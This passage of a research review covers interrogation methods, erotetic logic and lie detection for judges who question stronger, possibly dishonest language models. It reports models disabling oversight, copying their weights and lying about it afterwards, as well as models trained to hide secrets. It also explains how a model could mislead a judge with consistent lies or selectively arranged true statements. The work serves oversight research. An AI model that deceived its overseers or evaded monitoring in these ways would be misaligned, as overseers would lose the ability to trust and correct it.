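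Examiners also asked whether things that would follow from the claim were true. For example, if the claim is that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, an examiner might ask whether he is known for directing films. A "no" would count heavily against the claim, but a "yes" would leave it open, so strict erotetic implication would exclude this question. Such questions appeared in 87.5% of the examinations in which ChatGPT correctly rejected a claim, and in 70% of those in which GPT-3 did. The sample doesn't show that the questions caused the correct rejections, but it is some evidence for the "falsificationist" version of erotetic implication that Łupkowski and Urbański mention.

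The method often failed when the answerer's mistakes were consistent with one another. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the answerer had also got at least one question wrong. In one examination, the answerer claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When the examiner asked how many corners it has, the answerer again said eight and added that three edges meet at each. Both answers are true of a cube, so they did not contradict each other.

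These answerers were mistaken, not deceptive. Cohen and colleagues also asked models to give false answers, and ChatGPT rejected 84% to 98% of these in single examinations. But they told the model only to answer follow-up questions about its claim, not to defend it. The examiner was also never weaker than the answerer. Either the same model played both roles, or ChatGPT questioned the much smaller LLaMA-7B. A strong model trying to deceive a judge could give answers as consistent with each other as those about the octahedron.

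### Questions derived from an explanation

*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) leaves less of the choice to the examiner. A program breaks the original question and the model's explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. It then looks for statements that connect, and a language model turns them into a yes-no question. The program also records which answer is consistent with the explanation.

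In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner is donating items for auction and a Sikh guest is handing out flyers. Asked who is giving, the model explains that the Jewish guest is giving items and the Sikh guest is giving information, but then answers that only the Sikh guest is giving. The program connects "donating items" with "giving items" and generates a question about whether the first implies the second. A "yes" would contradict the model's answer.

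Villa and colleagues tried this on 20 questions from a dataset about social bias, which an older model, Flan-UL2, had answered. Human raters gave a follow-up question full marks if it was clear, could be answered yes or no, could reveal a contradiction and came with the right expected answer. The table compares the best version of the program with the best version of a method in which a language model wrote the questions unaided:

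| Method | Full marks | Lower marks | No usable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that looks for connected statements | 45.0% of 40 | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| Language model alone | 38.3% of 60 | 55.0% | 6.7% |

The difference in full marks could easily be due to chance. The program more clearly produced fewer bad questions, since a user can automatically detect and discard its failed attempts. But Villa and colleagues picked the best of 18 versions of the program and the best of nine versions of the other method, which makes results from such small samples even less reliable. The raters also judged whether a question *could* reveal a contradiction, not whether it did.

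Like the examiner in *LM vs LM*, the program tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. If the strong model explains that condition 11 holds because the insurer's letter extended the shop's cover, the program can ask whether the letter concerns the shop. A deceptive model will give the expected answer, "yes".

### Choosing the most informative question

Other researchers start from what the questioner doesn't know. *InfoGatherer* (2026) describes a system that plays a doctor or lawyer and questions a patient or client whose first description leaves out important facts. It represents its uncertainty with belief functions, which, unlike ordinary probabilities, can give weight to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. For example, if a symptom suggests flu or COVID according to a textbook, the system can put 60% on the pair and leave the other 40% uncommitted.

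The system first asks questions that should break up such groups, and then questions that should separate the remaining candidates. It stops when one candidate reaches 85%, or after 15 turns. The researchers tested it on 211 bar exam questions and 1,273 questions from medical exams. With the small model GPT-5-nano, the results were:

| How the system chose questions | Law: right | Turns | Medicine: right | Turns |
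|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model decided each time whether to ask or answer | 17.1% | 2.6 | 41.6% | 2.1 |
| The model asked until it felt confident | 27.2% | 9.4 | 59.1% | 10.7 |
| The model planned ahead to gain information | 32.8% | 4.9 | 63.8% | 7.6 |
| Reference documents and ordinary probabilities | 61.3% | 6.2 | 67.5% | 8.3 |
| Reference documents and belief functions | 66.5% | 5.9 | 69.3% | 7.4 |

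A model's confidence did not reliably indicate when it should stop asking questions. The evidence for belief functions is weaker. They scored two to six points higher than ordinary probabilities in both subjects and with both models, but some of these differences are small enough to be chance. The large increase in law scores between the third and fourth rows also depends on the model. With Qwen3 32B, planning ahead scored 60.8%, slightly better than documents with ordinary probabilities.

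The client was another language model instructed to answer from a list of facts, so it was honest, and the system relies on that honesty. When evidence conflicts, the system becomes less certain instead of picking a side, which would help a judge who hears two debaters disagree. But it treats a definite answer as certain evidence, so if the strong model replied that the cover was definitely continuous, and nothing else in the record addressed the point, the system would accept the claim as true.

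Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, offer the clearest evidence that a formal theory can improve the choice of questions. They wrote a program that always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. They then trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to copy the program's questions and to write down the program's belief state before each one.

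The experiments used three tasks. In the first, the model has to work out three hidden logic circuits from 18 of the 24 possible tests. In the second, it compares pairs of films with a simulated user ten times and then recommends a new film. In the third, it has to guess a secret word from a list of 40. Before training, the model never solved the circuits completely, and it needed an average of 32 attempts to find the word. After training, it solved 93% of the circuit puzzles and needed an average of 3.4 attempts to find the word.

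Li and colleagues also trained copies of the model on examples from a program that updated its beliefs the same way but asked random questions. These copies solved 59% of the circuit puzzles, compared with 93%, and picked the user's favourite film 18% of the time, compared with 35%. In the word game, they were less likely to finish within three attempts, though they took about as many attempts on average. Since the training examples differed only in the choice of questions, this is good evidence that the choice mattered.

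The skill did not transfer between puzzles. A model trained on two of the puzzles and tested on the third did no better than an untrained model, and in one case it did worse. The model seems to have learned a procedure for each puzzle. Similarly, a judge model trained to question permit applications might not get better at questioning claims about drug trials.

A program answered every question truthfully, so "what to believe" in the title means drawing the right conclusions from true answers. A lie might have an effect similar to a failure seen in about 2% of the word games, where the model wrongly crossed the secret word off its list and then repeated a single wrong guess until its turns ran out. A judge who believes a lie about condition 11 has also ruled out the truth, and will choose the remaining questions based on that mistake.

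### How people drop an alternative too soon

People also cross out possibilities that they shouldn't. The philosopher Philipp Koralus and his colleagues explain many such errors with the *erotetic theory of reasoning*. This theory describes how people reason, whereas Wiśniewski's logic specifies which questions validly follow from which.

According to the theory, people treat a list of alternatives as an implied question, "Which of these is it?", and treat the next piece of information as an answer. This saves effort, but it can eliminate an alternative that the information hasn't ruled out. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, give the following example:

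- Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.
- Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

About 60% of people say yes. The theory explains the mistake in three steps:

1. The first statement sets up two alternatives, one with Mary's ace and a king, the other with John's queen and a jack.
2. Sally's king matches the first alternative and has nothing in common with the second. People take it as the answer to "Which of these is it?" and drop the second.
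3. In the only alternative left, Mary has an ace.

But Sally can have a king even if the second alternative is true. John may have a queen and another player a jack, while Mary has no ace. Asking "Could John have a queen?" brings back the dropped alternative, and the conclusion that Mary has an ace no longer follows. Koralus has proved that someone who asks enough such questions will, in the limit, meet the usual standards of rationality.

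A strong model could exploit this mistake without saying anything false. Suppose the model tells the judge that either the insurer's letter covers the shop and gives a renewal date, or it covers the warehouse and gives an inspection date. The judge opens the letter, finds a renewal date and concludes that it covers the shop. But the letter covers the warehouse and gives both dates. The judge would avoid this mistake by asking whether a letter about the warehouse could also give a renewal date.

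### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Model judges might catch errors of this kind if they reasoned differently from people. Richardson and colleagues used software based on the theory to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacious answer. They presented the problems to 38 models as stories about alchemy, unknown creatures and other topics, and asked what, if anything, followed.

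The models' answers were logically correct 41% of the time on average, ranging from 19% to 92% across models. Models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, were no more accurate on these problems, but their wrong answers were somewhat more likely to be the mistakes the theory predicts people will make (a rank correlation of 0.36). The newest models tested date from early 2025, so current models may do much better.

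Reversing the order of the premises makes no logical difference, but it often changes what people conclude, and it affected the models too. Depending on the model, the reversal turned between 20% and 88% of fallacies into correct answers, and the effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. In the card example, someone who hears about Sally's king first is not yet looking for an answer to "Which of these is it?"

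A judge can therefore take the easy precaution of rereading the evidence in a different order to see whether the verdict changes. Richardson and colleagues did not test the remedy the theory suggests, which is to ask a further question that brings back the missing alternative. Their results also give a reason to doubt that adding model judges to a human panel will protect it, since the same arrangement of true statements may mislead both people and models.

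### A judgement that survives further questions

Koralus has turned this remedy into a standard for good judgement. A judgement is in *erotetic equilibrium* if considering any further question from an appropriate range would not change it. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, he argues that when someone else's question prompts a person to change their mind, the change is still the person's own if the question helped them towards equilibrium.

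The judge who concluded that the letter covers the shop is not in equilibrium, because a question about the warehouse would overturn the verdict. Equilibrium does not require the judge to have asked every question. Koralus accepts that trying to consider every possible question would paralyze people, and asks only that they respond to the questions that arise. A judge who quickly reaches a sound verdict can therefore be in equilibrium even if another judge who asked many more questions is not.

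The standard depends on which questions count as appropriate. For Koralus, these form an *inquiry complex*, a structured set that a community of truth-seekers agrees one must face before holding a serious view on a subject. Experienced permit officers might agree, for instance, that nobody should accept an insurer's letter without asking which building it concerns. A judge could fix such a list in advance, as Zhang and colleagues' organiser does with the requirements, but the list fails if it omits the question that matters.

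However, a verdict can be stable and false. Koralus notes that a tutor and a student may disagree even when both are in equilibrium. The more serious problem for a judge is that the answers may come from the strong model itself. If it answers every question on the permit officers' list and lies consistently, none of those questions will change the verdict. Further questions can correct the judge's inferences, but not a false answer that the judge can't check. Koralus also warns that a sophist can look much like a philosopher, because questions can distract as well as help.

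Koralus's HAI Lab at Oxford has released a first working version of the idea. *The Inquiry Complex* describes a program that takes users through questions drawn from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and tracks their progress towards equilibrium. It reports no tests of whether users' judgements improve.

### Questioning models that have lied

Researchers have also put follow-up questions to models that they knew had lied. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked the same 48 yes-no questions after every suspected lie. Some were about lying, some were factual and some were nonsense, such as whether swift ideas quake green. They asked each question separately and reset the conversation in between. A simple statistical classifier then used the pattern of answers to estimate the probability that the model had lied.

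Asking the model directly did not work well, because GPT-3.5 stood by its lies in more than 80% of cases. The classifier worked much better, even on models and kinds of lie that were not in its training data. The questions had nothing to do with the subject of the lie, so the questioner didn't need to know anything about that subject. If this had held up, a judge could have detected a lie about the insurance without understanding insurance.

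Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, used about 50 general questions, such as whether the model could explain its answer, and measured the probability that it would say "yes". They tried to detect whether hidden instructions had told the model to answer questions wrongly or to put bugs in its code:

| Task | Model | Asking about confidence after the answer | Token probabilities alone | Full set of follow-up questions |
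|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| Questions | GPT-4o-mini | 61.1% | 90.3% | 92.6% |
| Code | GPT-3.5 | 65.2% | 94.6% | 99.1% |
| Code | GPT-4o-mini | 53.3% | 88.5% | 100% |

However, for ordinary questions, the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words were almost as informative as the follow-up questions. The detector also identified models under hostile instructions, which may be easier than identifying a single lie by a usually honest model.

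Lies that a model tells in pursuit of a goal are closer to what worries overseers. OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 describes tests in which the model disabled its oversight or copied what it believed to be its own weights. When interviewed later, it usually kept up the deception. In one case, it claimed not to know how the oversight had been disabled, although the record was still in the conversation. Meinke also reports, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, that some models lied about their actions when questioned. An interviewer who has the log of the model's actions could refute such a denial, just as a judge who has the insurance policies can.

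The hardest test so far comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something about themselves. One group secretly believed that the user was a woman, for example, and denied it when asked. The models' private reasoning showed that they knew what they were hiding. On these models, a version of Pacchiardi and colleagues' unrelated questions had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, which is no better than tossing a coin. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers.)

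Asking "Did you lie?" and measuring the model's internal activity reached 0.65. A second model that read the private reasoning reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying. Training does not fully explain why the unrelated questions failed. Cooney, Africa and Irving report in their online summary of *Did you lie?* that these questions also failed when the researchers merely instructed models to keep the same secret about the user's gender.

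Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a more hopeful result in *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*. Models they had trained to lie could often identify their own lies when asked about them separately, scoring 0.82 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This resembles the debate protocol in which the opponent questions a separate copy of a debater. But Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most earlier models of this kind believed the truth they were supposed to hide. A model that has only learned to say something false isn't lying, so it is hard to tell what success or failure at detecting its "lies" means.

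Confessions can also be false. When Cooney and colleagues asked an ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B yes-no questions about hidden goals and similar secrets, it answered 17% to 27% of them by confessing to things it had never been trained to do. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that give the same denial of the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely, so the text of the denial can't show which model is lying.

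One of Cooney and colleagues' checks supports Łupkowski's advice to set tasks instead of asking for declarations. The model that assumed the user was a woman denied knowing the user's gender. But when the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it used the feminine forms of the words for "went" and "pleased". On tasks like this, which the models had not seen in training, the assumed gender showed up in the answer or the private reasoning 60% to 78% of the time. However, the questioner has to suspect the secret before designing a task that would reveal it.

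Even a perfect lie detector would not be enough. Anthropic (2026) points out that a detector assesses only what a model asserts, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. For example, it would not flag the consultant who answers two questions accurately but never mentions condition 11.

### The comparison that nobody has made

No published experiment appears to have compared questions chosen by a formal theory with ordinary questions put to a stronger, dishonest model. The existing studies each have some of the necessary parts:

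| Study | Who answered | How the questions were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Mistaken models, no stronger than the examiner | By the examiner |
| Villa and colleagues | A mistaken model | By formal patterns, or by a language model |
| *InfoGatherer* | An honest simulated client | By belief functions, or by other methods |
| Li and colleagues | A truthful program | By expected information gain, or at random |
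| Pacchiardi and colleagues | Models told or trained to lie | From a fixed list |
| Sam and colleagues | Models told to answer wrongly | From a fixed list |
| Cooney and colleagues | Models told or trained to lie | From a fixed list |

The studies that compare ways of choosing questions use honest or mistaken answerers, while the studies with dishonest answerers use fixed lists of questions. Zhang and colleagues' simulations come close to combining the two, because Sonnet defended wrong answers against a weaker judge, but the judge always followed its own suspicions, so the simulations didn't compare different ways of choosing questions.

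Researchers could fairly easily combine these parts in one experiment. They could instruct a strong model to defend false claims about a set of documents while weaker judges question it. Some judges would ask whatever they liked. Others would have to write down, before each question, which verdicts each possible answer would rule out, or pick the question with the highest expected information gain. All the judges would need to look up a few facts in the documents, because even the best questions cannot expose a model that lies consistently unless the judge can check some of its answers.
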